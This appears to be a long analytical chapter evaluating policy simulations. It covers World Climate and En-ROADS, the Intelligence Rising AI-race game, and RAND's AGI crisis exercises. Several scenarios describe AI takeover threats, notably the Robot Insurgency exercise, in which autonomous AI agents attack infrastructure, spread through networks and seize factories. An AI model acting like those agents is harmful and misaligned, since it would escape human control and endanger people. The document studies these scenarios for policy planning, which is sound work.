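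The political result attracted the most attention. In the United States, people who oppose government regulation are more likely to doubt climate change, and 40 per cent of the American players opposed regulation. They started out less worried than the other players and less likely to accept that humans are the main cause, yet they gained at least as much. The gap over the human cause shrank from 21 points to 9. Rooney-Varga and colleagues also reported that the two groups no longer differed significantly after the session. However, because they ran 104 statistical tests, they guarded against false alarms by accepting a difference only if chance would produce it less than about once in 2,000 times. Such a strict threshold also makes real differences easier to miss. By the usual standard of one in 20, the opponents of regulation still lagged in urgency and in all three kinds of knowledge.

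Players who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to report a stronger intent to act. Learning more was not linked to stronger intent once the researchers accounted for these changes in feeling. This counts against Fuller's hope that people with total information would do the logical thing. But these are correlations between answers on the same surveys, so they can't show that the feelings caused the intentions.

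The evaluation has other limits. The researchers built the exercise and ran many of the sessions, and they had no comparison group. They measured what players said they would do, and after two hours of being asked to protect the climate, players know which answers the organisers would like. Self-selection seems a smaller concern, because the 44 per cent of players for whom the session was a compulsory part of a course or programme on something else gained about as much as those who had chosen to come.

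### Eighty-one or 85 per cent?

The headline figures for World Climate depend on which players they count. MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) leads with the finding that 81 per cent of players felt more motivated to combat climate change. In the survey, 40 per cent said their motivation had risen a lot, 41 per cent said it had risen a little, and 14 per cent said it had stayed high.

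In an early announcement, before the Paris climate conference of 2015, Climate Interactive gave a figure of 85 per cent, which leaves out people who were already highly motivated. Leaving them out of the 2018 survey would raise its figure from 81 to about 94 per cent (81 out of 86). If 14 per cent of the early respondents were also highly motivated to begin with, the 85 per cent would fall to about 73 per cent of everyone. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the 85 and 81 per cent figures are not comparable. Half of the 81 per cent answered "a little".

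### Does it beat a lecture, and does it last?

Climate Interactive's announcement also mentioned a study comparing World Climate with lectures, reading and discussion, but gave no result. In 2018 Rooney-Varga and colleagues still listed a comparison with traditional teaching as future work. Their case against lectures rests on earlier research, which found that lectures on climate change have little impact. A teacher deciding between the exercise and three good lessons therefore has no direct evidence from World Climate to guide the choice.

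According to the same announcement, 89 per cent of respondents remembered the exercise and its main insights one to four years later. People who had forgotten it were presumably less likely to fill in the survey.

MIT Sloan's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* describes a study of school and college students from disadvantaged backgrounds. The researchers invited the 39 students whose sense of urgency had risen most and interviewed 12 of them between two weeks and nine months after the session. Most or all of the 12 said they had become more confident that a group could make a difference and had since taken action, such as urging others to act. They also found the exercise more engaging than lectures. Because the exercise had worked best on these students, the interviews help show how it can affect someone, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

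*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (2021), by Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, bears directly on shared values. It distinguishes people who favour individual freedom, competition and clear hierarchies from people who favour interdependence and equality. Among Americans, the first group generally sees less risk in climate change. The paper reports that players who started in the first group moved substantially towards the second after World Climate. This is about the strongest sign so far that an afternoon's play can change values. But grouping players by their first answers again guarantees some drift towards the average, whatever the game's effect. And a player who has come to value equality more does not yet share a goal with the Chinese or Indian government. To count as a change in values, the shift would also have to last after players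 return to ordinary life.

### The En-ROADS exercises

En-ROADS, a second model from the same developers, lets users change nearly 30 settings that affect emissions, such as carbon prices, subsidies and economic growth, and see the effect on energy and temperature. In the Climate Action Simulation, a role-play built around the model, players look for a set of policies that works.

All the studies so far combined the model with the role-play. An online experiment with 249 students at a German distance-learning university tested the model without the role-play. It randomly assigned students to spend eight minutes either using En-ROADS alone or looking at screenshots of it, including one that showed how to hold warming to 1.5 °C. Those who used the model rated carbon pricing as more effective than the others did, and subsidies for renewable energy as less effective. They also felt better able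 to judge climate policies, but they were no more worried and no more willing to act. The experiment could detect only medium-sized effects, and those in the 2018 survey were smaller, so it doesn't settle whether the negotiation produces the emotional effects. It does suggest that a few minutes with a model has little emotional effect. Students who had used En-ROADS were also more likely to choose carbon removal as the most important measure, although present technology removes very little.

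*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the full role-play. According to Climate Interactive's summary, *New Study* (2025), many of the more than 1,200 participants took real action that they attributed to the exercise, and the effects lasted for months. These results go beyond the intentions reported in the 2018 survey, but they still rely on participants' explanations of their own behaviour.

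In a study published in 2026, researchers ran En-ROADS sessions with 949 decision-makers, including state legislators, diplomats and executives. According to UMass Lowell, which led the work, about 32 per cent of them, or roughly 300 people, completed surveys both before and after. The study's full title, as listed in MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026), says that the simulation "spurs climate action among decision-makers". Because about two thirds of the participants did not complete both surveys, that claim needs evidence beyond the surveys.

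The best design for such support is already in use. More than 120 members of the US Congress have attended En-ROADS workshops, and *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* is collecting their speeches, posts and legislative work from the year before and the year after, so the data don't depend on members' memories or explanations. The study would still need to follow similar members who did not attend, because an election or a heatwave can change what everyone in Congress says.

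### What the referee can and cannot settle

No delegation in World Climate controls the C-ROADS model, whereas a disappointed team at Emory's World Game could blame the player who had judged its answer. India and the United States can argue over who should cut emissions first, but they cannot negotiate how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb. Delegations can also see from the model how little each can do alone. In the first round above, if the European Union cut its remaining emissions to zero by 2050, the world's fossil emissions would fall by only 3 per cent.

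Sceptical players can test C-ROADS by changing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or how much methane escapes from the Arctic, and running the same pledges again. The model is free and runs on a laptop, an advantage the World Game's players at Carbondale did not have in 1970.

Players may wrongly trust the model on questions it doesn't calculate, such as whether countries will keep their pledges. C-ROADS assumes they will. In the exercise, no parliament rejects the agreement and no new president withdraws from it, although the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris accord. Sterman and colleagues had named ratification as the great obstacle to a treaty, but their delegates never have to get the agreement ratified.

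Some researchers are now building politics into climate models. In *Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment modelling* (Di Benedetto, Lackner et al., 2026), households vote every four model years for a green or a brown party. A climate policy may lose public support if it hurts the economy, or gain it if it strengthens green industries. A facilitator can get part of this effect without a new model. After the second round, players acting as each delegation's citizens could vote on it, having seen the cost of its pledges but not the temperature chart.

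Giving players a bill for their emissions cuts matters because even deep cuts in World Climate cost nothing. The memo gives delegates reasons to hold out, but the model doesn't make a country poorer for promising to cut emissions by 4 per cent a year. The result can therefore improve in a second round simply because players type larger numbers. In Fish Banks, by contrast, players give up money when they leave a ship in port. World Climate is therefore good for teaching what a set of promises would achieve, but weak for teaching why governments make small promises or break them.

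### Why AI has no C-ROADS

A designer who wanted a similar model to judge agreements in a game about AI would lack most of what made C-ROADS possible. Carbon is conserved, so every tonne a power station emits ends up in the air, water, soil or living things, and scientists can check the total. Nobody knows of a comparable law linking the amount of safety testing to the number of accidents. Scientists can also check a climate model against a long record, but there is no such record for the disasters that most worry AI researchers, because those have never happened.

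AI is also harder to measure in fixed units. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, but developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. Rivals and attackers also react in ways the atmosphere doesn't. A rival that hears a pledge to slow down may speed up, and an attacker will look for the one company with poor safeguards.

Some parts of the problem can still be counted, and a designer can build a small, sound model of those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million advanced chips, buys 4 million a year and scraps a fifth of its stock each year. It offers to freeze its purchases at 4 million a year. That sounds like a limit, but the country scraps only 2 million chips in the first year, so its stock grows to 12 million, and after five years it has nearly 17 million. The growth stops only at 20 million, when the country scraps as many chips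 as it buys. The stock behaves like the water in the bathtub, and players can work it out on a spreadsheet. Negotiators who have seen this will ask for a limit on the stock rather than on purchases.

The chance of an accident can't come from a spreadsheet in the same way, but the players can estimate it openly. Before the game, each team writes down the probability that one untested system causes a serious accident in a year. Suppose one team writes 2 per cent and the other 10. If both countries rush for five years, with one untested system each, the chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent on the first estimate and 65 per cent on the second. The facilitator can roll dice for both estimates, so the teams see how much of their quarrel is about the estimate rather than each other. This serves the same purpose as letting sceptics change the settings in C-ROADS, but the facilitator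 should say plainly that the numbers are the players' opinions.

Some games about AI don't need a computer model. The exercise on the incident channel depends on which clauses the other government would accept, which no equation can determine. The specialists who marked the ten clauses act as referees, and the instructor can ask them to explain any verdict that students dispute.

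## Writing the rules for an AI race: Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players race to build advanced AI. It has no model like C-ROADS to calculate the results, so a facilitator with dice settles nearly everything. The game's designers spent about three years deciding which parts of the race to write into rules. Those decisions, and the facilitators' rulings on everything else, shaped how 43 games turned out.

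### From free role-play to fixed rules

Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), got the idea in 2017 from a three-person role-play about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years he tried out loose versions with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 players.

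In the free-form games, players could be presidents, generals, company heads, academics or campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. The designers wanted the games to be realistic but still allow for unlikely events. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, so that unlikely events would occur about as often as they do in life. The facilitator decided the results of players' actions. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a basic income that kept most people content. AGI existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

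Players mostly wanted to play again, but the stories varied so much that the designers struggled to find patterns in them. Each story depended on what one facilitator believed about AI. So in late summer 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop in Oxford and wrote the first structured version. It had eight roles: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defence secretary of the United States, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Research now followed a fixed chart, and dice decided whether it succeeded. CSER says the fixed rules made sessions more consistent, opened them to a wider range of players and required less expertise from the facilitator.

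Because of the pandemic, the team began testing an online version in April 2020, with a simpler research chart and explicit conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which drew on research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study.

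### How a turn works

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies, usually one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Each team has scores for hard power (its armed forces), soft power (its ability to persuade and attract), cyber power (hacking and defending against hackers) and budget. It also has AI researchers, called talent. The slides that introduce the game to players, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow for four to six rounds of about half an hour. Each round stands for two years.

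1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It might pass a law, blockade a port or hack a laboratory. At least one action must be public.
3. Each team assigns all its researchers to projects, openly or in secret.
4. When every team has committed itself, the facilitator works out all the results together, tells teams privately about secret moves and describes how the world has changed.

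Teams choose their moves without seeing one another's, so they cannot wait to find out whether their partners have kept a promise. Because each team is limited to two actions, a government worried about disinformation, unemployment and an arms treaty has to neglect one of them.

Researchers work through a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries lead to others. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. At the fourth and last level, players can reach AGI, which the game defines as a system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of tools that would change society just as radically.

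Teams benefit from discoveries during the game. A team with a general language model gets an extra researcher and can use the model to build a product worth one point of budget, or automated propaganda worth one point of soft power. Some applications also create a "concern", such as misinformation, which lowers a global stability score unless somebody deals with it. The team that builds the application keeps the gain, but all four teams share the harm, just as all the companies in Fish Banks share the harm when one adds a ship.

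A team wins if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive services, or if one of its four scores rises three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops one of the top-level systems without enough safety measures.

### One turn with numbers

The following turn is an illustration with invented scores and rolls. As in the real game, the facilitator rolls six-sided dice and counts a 5 or 6 as a success. The illustration also assumes that each point or researcher a team commits gives it one die and that one success is enough. China starts with 6 points of cyber power, the United States and Alphabet with 4 each, and Tencent with 3. The table shows only the moves that matter here.

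| Team and move | Public? | Dice | Chance of success | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** founds a joint safety laboratory with China | Yes | 3 | 70% | 2, 5, 1: succeeds |
| **United States** tries to strengthen its cyber power | No | 2 | 56% | 3, 4: fails |
| **China** opens a cyber-security academy | Yes | 3 | 70% | 6, 2, 4: succeeds |
| **China** hacks Alphabet | No | 4 | 80% | 1, 5, 5, 2: succeeds |
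| **Alphabet** puts four researchers on a new technology | No | 4 | 80% | 1, 6, 3, 2: succeeds |
| **Alphabet** puts one researcher on safety | Yes | 1 | 33% | 4: fails |

The players hear that the United States and China have founded a laboratory together and that China has opened an academy, but not that Alphabet has made a breakthrough or that China has stolen a copy of it. Alphabet's project and China's attack each had an 80 per cent chance of success, so China had a 64 per cent chance of getting the technology. Its own two researchers would have had a 56 per cent chance of discovering it, and China can now use them for something else. Stealing is therefore worthwhile in this game, at least against a team that has put nothing into defence.

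The academy raises China's cyber power to 7, three points above the next highest. If everyone can see the scores, the Americans now know that China, their partner in the laboratory, will win unless somebody closes the gap within a turn. China may have meant the academy only for defence, but the Americans have no way to tell. If either of their two dice had come up 5 or 6, their score would have risen to 5, and they could have spent the next turn on the laboratory.

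### What second place is worth

The slides define how a team wins and how everyone loses, but not how bad a rival's victory is for a team, which affects what the team should do at the end of the game. For example, suppose a team values its own victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. A rival is about to win safely, and the team can stop this only by releasing its own system first, which has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.3. The team should therefore release it if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, but wait if it thinks a rival's victory is half as good as its own, since waiting is then worth 0.5. In general, a team gains by releasing its system whenever the chance of safety is higher than the value it puts on the rival's victory.

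People used to board games tend to gamble, since in most board games everybody except the winner loses equally. An instructor can counter this by giving a team 10 points for winning, 5 if a rival wins safely and none for a catastrophe. A joint victory for all four teams would discourage gambling even more, but it might make the race seem easier to escape than it really is.

Several teams often reach the top level in the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and one failure leads to a bad ending for everyone. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three. So a company that joins in because its rivals will go ahead anyway still makes disaster more likely.

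### Who played, and who remembered

The study covers 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the rest, including seven for university courses, seven for think tanks or charities, four for AI companies and two for insurers. Those games usually had 8 to 12 players.

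In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked or were training to work in AI development or governance. Groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 28 were for groups in Britain or the United States. The designers say their players have tended to be younger, richer and better educated than most people.

The evidence comes from what three facilitators observed and remembered. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. After each game, they were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They completed 17, enough for 40 per cent of the games. They also wrote the client a report after about a quarter of the games.

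Alexander Saeri, a co-author who facilitated none of the games, prepared a reminder for each facilitator from their own forms. The facilitators then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, what kept recurring in play, and how their own views had changed. They put the answers on virtual sticky notes and together sorted them into groups.

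The three sensibly wrote their lists separately, but they had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent opinions. There was no form for 26 games, so the evidence from those games depends on memory, and people remember a nuclear war better than a dull compromise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give few counts. They write that the losing side attacked in "quite a few games", which could mean 8 or 20.

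### What kept happening

Players divided into national blocs. The Chinese government and Tencent teams spent most of their turns planning at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American government players spent the early turns trying to win over American companies, which often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

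Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful hack late in the game could wipe out a research lead that players had spent hours building. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power tended to be more destabilising than building up armed forces, and suggest that this is because players can do it in secret.

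Teams playing companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, and many of the players believed it. But no team with a top-level system ready ever delayed its release over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Some games went better because players had paused AI development before anyone could build such a system. If real companies behave the same way, an agreement must take effect before any of them can build one.

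Few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder the more effort players had put into monitoring each other, but usually at least one team with plenty of researchers cheated anyway. Treaties that players drafted in a hurry near the end were often followed by hacking or war within minutes. Inspections of companies might have helped, but players rarely made them a priority.

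In the earlier games, Avin and colleagues noticed that agreements came more easily when talks started early or when an accident or unsafe project gave everyone a common fear. This fits Root's model, in which only shared dangers make cooperation possible.

Most of the cooperation that did occur was led by governments, which took over companies or formed partnerships with them. The facilitators thought that nationalisation combined with an international agreement offered the best chance of a good ending. The losing bloc still sometimes attacked to stop the leader, using hackers, troops or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize the factories that make advanced chips. These invasions slowed AI research but did not stop it.

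### Which patterns came from the rules?

Some of these patterns follow closely from decisions that the designers or facilitators had made beforehand.

| What happened in play | What the designers or facilitators had decided |
|---|---|
| **Companies raced ahead of governments** | Companies would do so unless governments acted early |
| **AI advanced very quickly** | The pace should be faster than the designers' own best estimates |
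| **China nationalised companies more easily than the United States** | American teams had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts |
| **American policy swung back and forth** | Dice would decide an election every two turns |
| **China and Tencent acted as one team** | Nothing: the players did this unprompted |

The designers may still have been right. American presidents do face Congress and the courts, and AI progress was closer to the game's fast pace than the designers had expected. But a player who concludes from the game that China's political system makes AI easier to control has learned what the facilitators assumed when they made their rulings. The alliance between China and Tencent is better evidence of what players believe, though they may also be wrong.

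Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Most of them came from Europe and the United States and felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so the portrayal mainly reflects how Western players interested in AI imagine the Chinese government. Even the Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one after an election.

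The players were interested in AI risk, and people who worry about unsafe AI should be more cautious than average, so it is surprising that none of them held back a finished system. But they may also have arrived expecting a race that ends in disaster and acted it out. Separating these effects would require running the game with other kinds of people.

Some research supports using role-play to learn about the world. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts very poorly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's role. Groups that acted out the roles together did much better. However, those researchers could check the predictions against the actual decisions, which nobody can do yet for a race to AGI. Good results from role-play elsewhere also don't show that this game's dice and victory conditions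 are realistic.

Running Intelligence Rising another 43 times would show more precisely what this game produces, but it would tell us little more about governments. Comparing it with games by other designers, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest, would be better. Games with the policy tree would also be a useful comparison. Players in government roles struggled to invent effective regulations and usually reacted to harms that had already appeared. If they still waited for harms when given a ready-made list of policies, a lack of ideas would be a less likely explanation.

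### Letting the other side survive

The facilitators concluded that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that protects the autonomy of states with opposed ideologies. Under such an agreement, whichever side develops the most powerful AI first would let the other keep its government and values. Without this, the side that is behind may see its rival's success as the end of its own independence. In the games, the facilitators had often watched careful safety work fail because a state started a war rather than live under its rival's values. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet they say they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if the West's autonomy is protected.

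The earlier arithmetic shows why such a promise might work. Suppose a state values a future under its rival's control at 0.1 and a future in which the rival wins but leaves it alone at 0.8. Without a promise, it should release its own system if that system has more than a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If it thinks the promise has a 50 per cent chance of being kept, the rival's victory is worth 0.45 to it (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.1), so it should hold back any system with less than a 45 per cent chance of being safe.

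That still depends on trusting the winner to keep its promise after becoming strong enough to ignore it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine China promising to let Western states build their own advanced systems later, and ask what would stop it from going back on its word. They think both sides would need to build safeguards into the AI systems and let inspectors check them, which would mean cooperating on some of their most closely guarded technology.

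The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy covers. An AI system that follows the Chinese government's principles might censor its users, and Western states that could not build their own AI systems might have to rely on it. Some governments want territory that others hold or claim. The facilitators cite Russia's ambitions, Taiwan and the two Koreas, and do not know whether fear of AI would make these disputes easier to settle.

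The two sides can make this kind of agreement without sharing values. Each accepts that a form of government it dislikes may last indefinitely. But a winner with little left to fear from the loser would need its own reasons to keep the promise, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus.

Intelligence Rising cannot show whether a winner would keep its promises, because the game ends when somebody wins. A designer could add a final turn in which the winner secretly decides whether to keep them. There is also little evidence that agreements to slow down or work together are necessary. Few games included such an agreement, so the facilitators drew that conclusion largely from watching games without one go wrong.

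### Players' beliefs and later versions

CSER says one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, companies and students. The facilitators think it can do this. They report seeing big changes in some players' beliefs, and say many players became more humble about planning after other teams wrecked their plans. They describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games.

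A more rigorous evaluation by Lara Mani and the same three facilitators, based on surveys and interviews, was still forthcoming when the journal version of the study appeared in February 2025. Surveys before and after play could show whether the game makes radical change seem more plausible to players, but players could still misjudge how likely it is.

Only a few details of later versions are public. The game in the study focused on large companies, and its designers admitted that this missed the smaller firms that were producing many of the best systems. By March 2025, players could also represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. A game took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form, and Gruetzemacher said attempts to make it shorter had failed. The length is awkward for schools. He also told Axios that online players tended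 to lose interest or answer their email.

A feature documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, shows senior technologists, military strategists and policymakers wargaming an AI crisis. In *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, an appeal for money to show the film and run more wargames, Creative Visions does not say whether they played this game.

The choice of teams matters more for teaching than the choice of companies. When the game was still free-form, the designers tried including groups that could neither build nor directly regulate advanced AI, but found that these groups had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out makes sense in a game about who decides how the race turns out, but in a classroom it means that nobody speaks for the countries and people who would have to live with the result.

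*AGI development role playing game* describes one player's attempt at a partial remedy, a variant for 8 to 20 players that adds the AI alignment community (researchers who try to make AI systems follow human intentions) to the usual four teams. Each team also has weaknesses that limit what it can do. An instructor could add a team of countries without advanced AI in the same way, but would have to give it some power, such as control over minerals or electricity that the others need. Otherwise its players would have little to do during the four-hour game.

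## Choosing roles and scenarios for AI crisis exercises

The choice of roles limits what an AI crisis exercise can teach about coordination. In Intelligence Rising, a team could retaliate against another team that broke a promise to it. Many AI crisis exercises don't allow this because all the players represent one government and the designers script the rival's moves in advance. If every player represents Washington, they can work out what they want from Beijing, but no player can refuse on Beijing's behalf.

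### Advising one president

Since 2025 RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a crisis involving advanced AI. Players need no preparation. RAND had earlier used the same method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six later sessions, held in the first half of 1995, in which players faced attacks on information systems during an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States.

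Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of one such exercise. The players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but doesn't have to imitate the person who heads it.

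In the first turn, the committee learns that someone has attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to advise the president. The story then jumps forward a week, and the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players advise the president again and reconsider their earlier advice.

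The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents were acting on their own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close help. A few measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

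In the second turn, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to be set up before any such crisis. The exercise took place more than a year before the two governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents.

The rules let players recommend cooperation but gave them no way to attempt it. A player acting for Beijing might have asked whether the agents were American, or whether Washington would open its own networks to Chinese engineers in return. If the committee had sent ships towards Taiwan in the first turn, that player would have read the appeal for help a week later with those ships off China's coast. RAND wrote the scenario beforehand, so the consequences of the first turn's advice did not carry over in this way.

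Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. The groups' agreement about China is mildly reassuring given these differences, but it reflects the views of one professional circle, because RAND had invited nearly all the players for their knowledge of American policy or AI.

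Smith and colleagues at RAND designed the exercise to learn what judgments officials would have to make, what capabilities they would lack and what plans they should write in advance, not to test whether a deal would hold. A single committee suits that purpose, and busy officials can spare two hours for the exercise.

### Four crises for the same committee

The scenario can matter as much as the roles. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please*, summarises six sessions in which players again advised the president. This time American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone companies. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove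 its involvement.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit their access while they still had it. Some suggested stealing the model. Several spoke of "use it or lose it", since a secret way into a network is useless once the other side has closed it. But the players knew little about how capable the system was or how far American models had advanced.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis that begins when China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then says it has got there first and asks the US government for support. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China spreads propaganda among Americans who are angry about losing jobs to AI, then escalates to physical attacks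 on AI infrastructure.

| Scenario | Sessions | Who or what threatens the United States | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot Insurgency** | 4 | AI agents that nobody controls | Cooperate with China, once they knew the agents were to blame |
| **Two Moonshots** | 6 | China's programme, or AGI itself | Counter China or seek an understanding with it, depending on the player |
| **Cyber Surprise** | 6 | A Chinese AI system, and attacks of uncertain origin | Many favoured sabotage or using their spying access at once |
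| **Societal Warfare** | 7 | Chinese propaganda and physical attacks | Identify attackers faster and respond with allies |

Players in Robot Insurgency sought China's cooperation after the briefing described an enemy that also threatened China, while players in Societal Warfare, where the script made China the attacker, focused on how to respond to it. Someone who attended only one of these sessions could leave with a strong but misleading impression of what American officials would do in an AI crisis.

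The committee in Two Moonshots split. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or hindering the Chinese programme, while those who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players' sense of how much time they had depended on how each defined AGI. The players had the same briefing and served the same president, yet they disagreed about which danger should come first, a difference in values that designers often expect between governments. Some of the disagreement was about facts, especially how dangerous AI is, so more evidence might have narrowed it.

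RAND has also combined the results of many sessions. Its first synthesis covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026 in five scenarios, which were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and the other in Korea. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, in Business and Civil Society and a scenario called Economic Crisis. Because Business and Civil Society appears in both reports, adding their totals would probably count some sessions twice.

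Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, had earlier given a different figure of 52 sessions, which covers nine scenarios and is not the sum of the two syntheses. He also counts more than 1,400 hours of play, which is consistent with 52 two-hour sessions of 13 or 14 players each. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to "hundreds" of simulations. Even hundreds would be better evidence of how many people have practised for a crisis than of how governments would treat each other in one.

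The second synthesis drew on a wider group, including business and civil-society leaders, with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. They found no easy solution to the American dilemma that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could let China gain ground. RAND recommends that countries coordinate how they tax AI, so that companies and capital do not simply move. Tax coordination is itself a social dilemma, because if every country taxes an AI company's profits at 30 per cent, any one of them can attract the company by charging 15. An exercise can do little to test the recommendation unless a player represents a country that would gain by staying out.

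Other results from the series concern capabilities the United States could build by itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists more intelligence and counterintelligence among the proposed capabilities, as well as better surveillance for biological threats. Another government would welcome an early warning of an epidemic but might see the extra intelligence work as hostile. Because the exercise has no foreign players, the committee has little reason to consider this difference.

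### When the rival can answer back

RAND has also built games in which rival states affect one another. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one about how AGI might change relations between states. The game explores how national leaders handle the development of AGI and its spread through their societies while also facing economic, military and cultural problems. In Intelligence Rising, play ends when someone wins, so players never deal with the consequences. A game that includes the deployment of AGI gives players a reason to think about what each side would do with its power.

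RAND introduced Breakwater in April 2026. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers wanted to know when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

Those beliefs can affect whether a government attacks. Suppose it thinks its rival has a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and that bombing the rival's data centres would cut this to 30 per cent. If it considers the likely retaliation as bad as a 15-point rise in the rival's chances, the attack seems worthwhile. If the rival has spread its computers over many protected sites, the same attack would cut its chances only to 50 per cent and would no longer seem worthwhile.

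| How bad it would be to come second | Gain from attacking exposed data centres | Gain from attacking protected ones | Cost of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 points: the loser soon catches up** | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| **100 points: the winner dominates for good** | 30 | 10 | 15 |

The government attacks only if it believes that coming second would be a lasting disaster and the rival's data centres are exposed. If the data centres are exposed, attacking is worthwhile once the loss from coming second exceeds 50 points, because 30 per cent of 50 is 15. If they are protected, the loss would have to exceed 150 points.

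A game about preventive war needs moves that make attacks pointless, as well as moves for attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when submarines carrying nuclear missiles made it hard for either superpower to gain by striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also from RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A designer could turn both ideas into moves by letting a team protect its data centres or invite the other side to inspect them. Without such moves, players may attack because the rules give them no better option.

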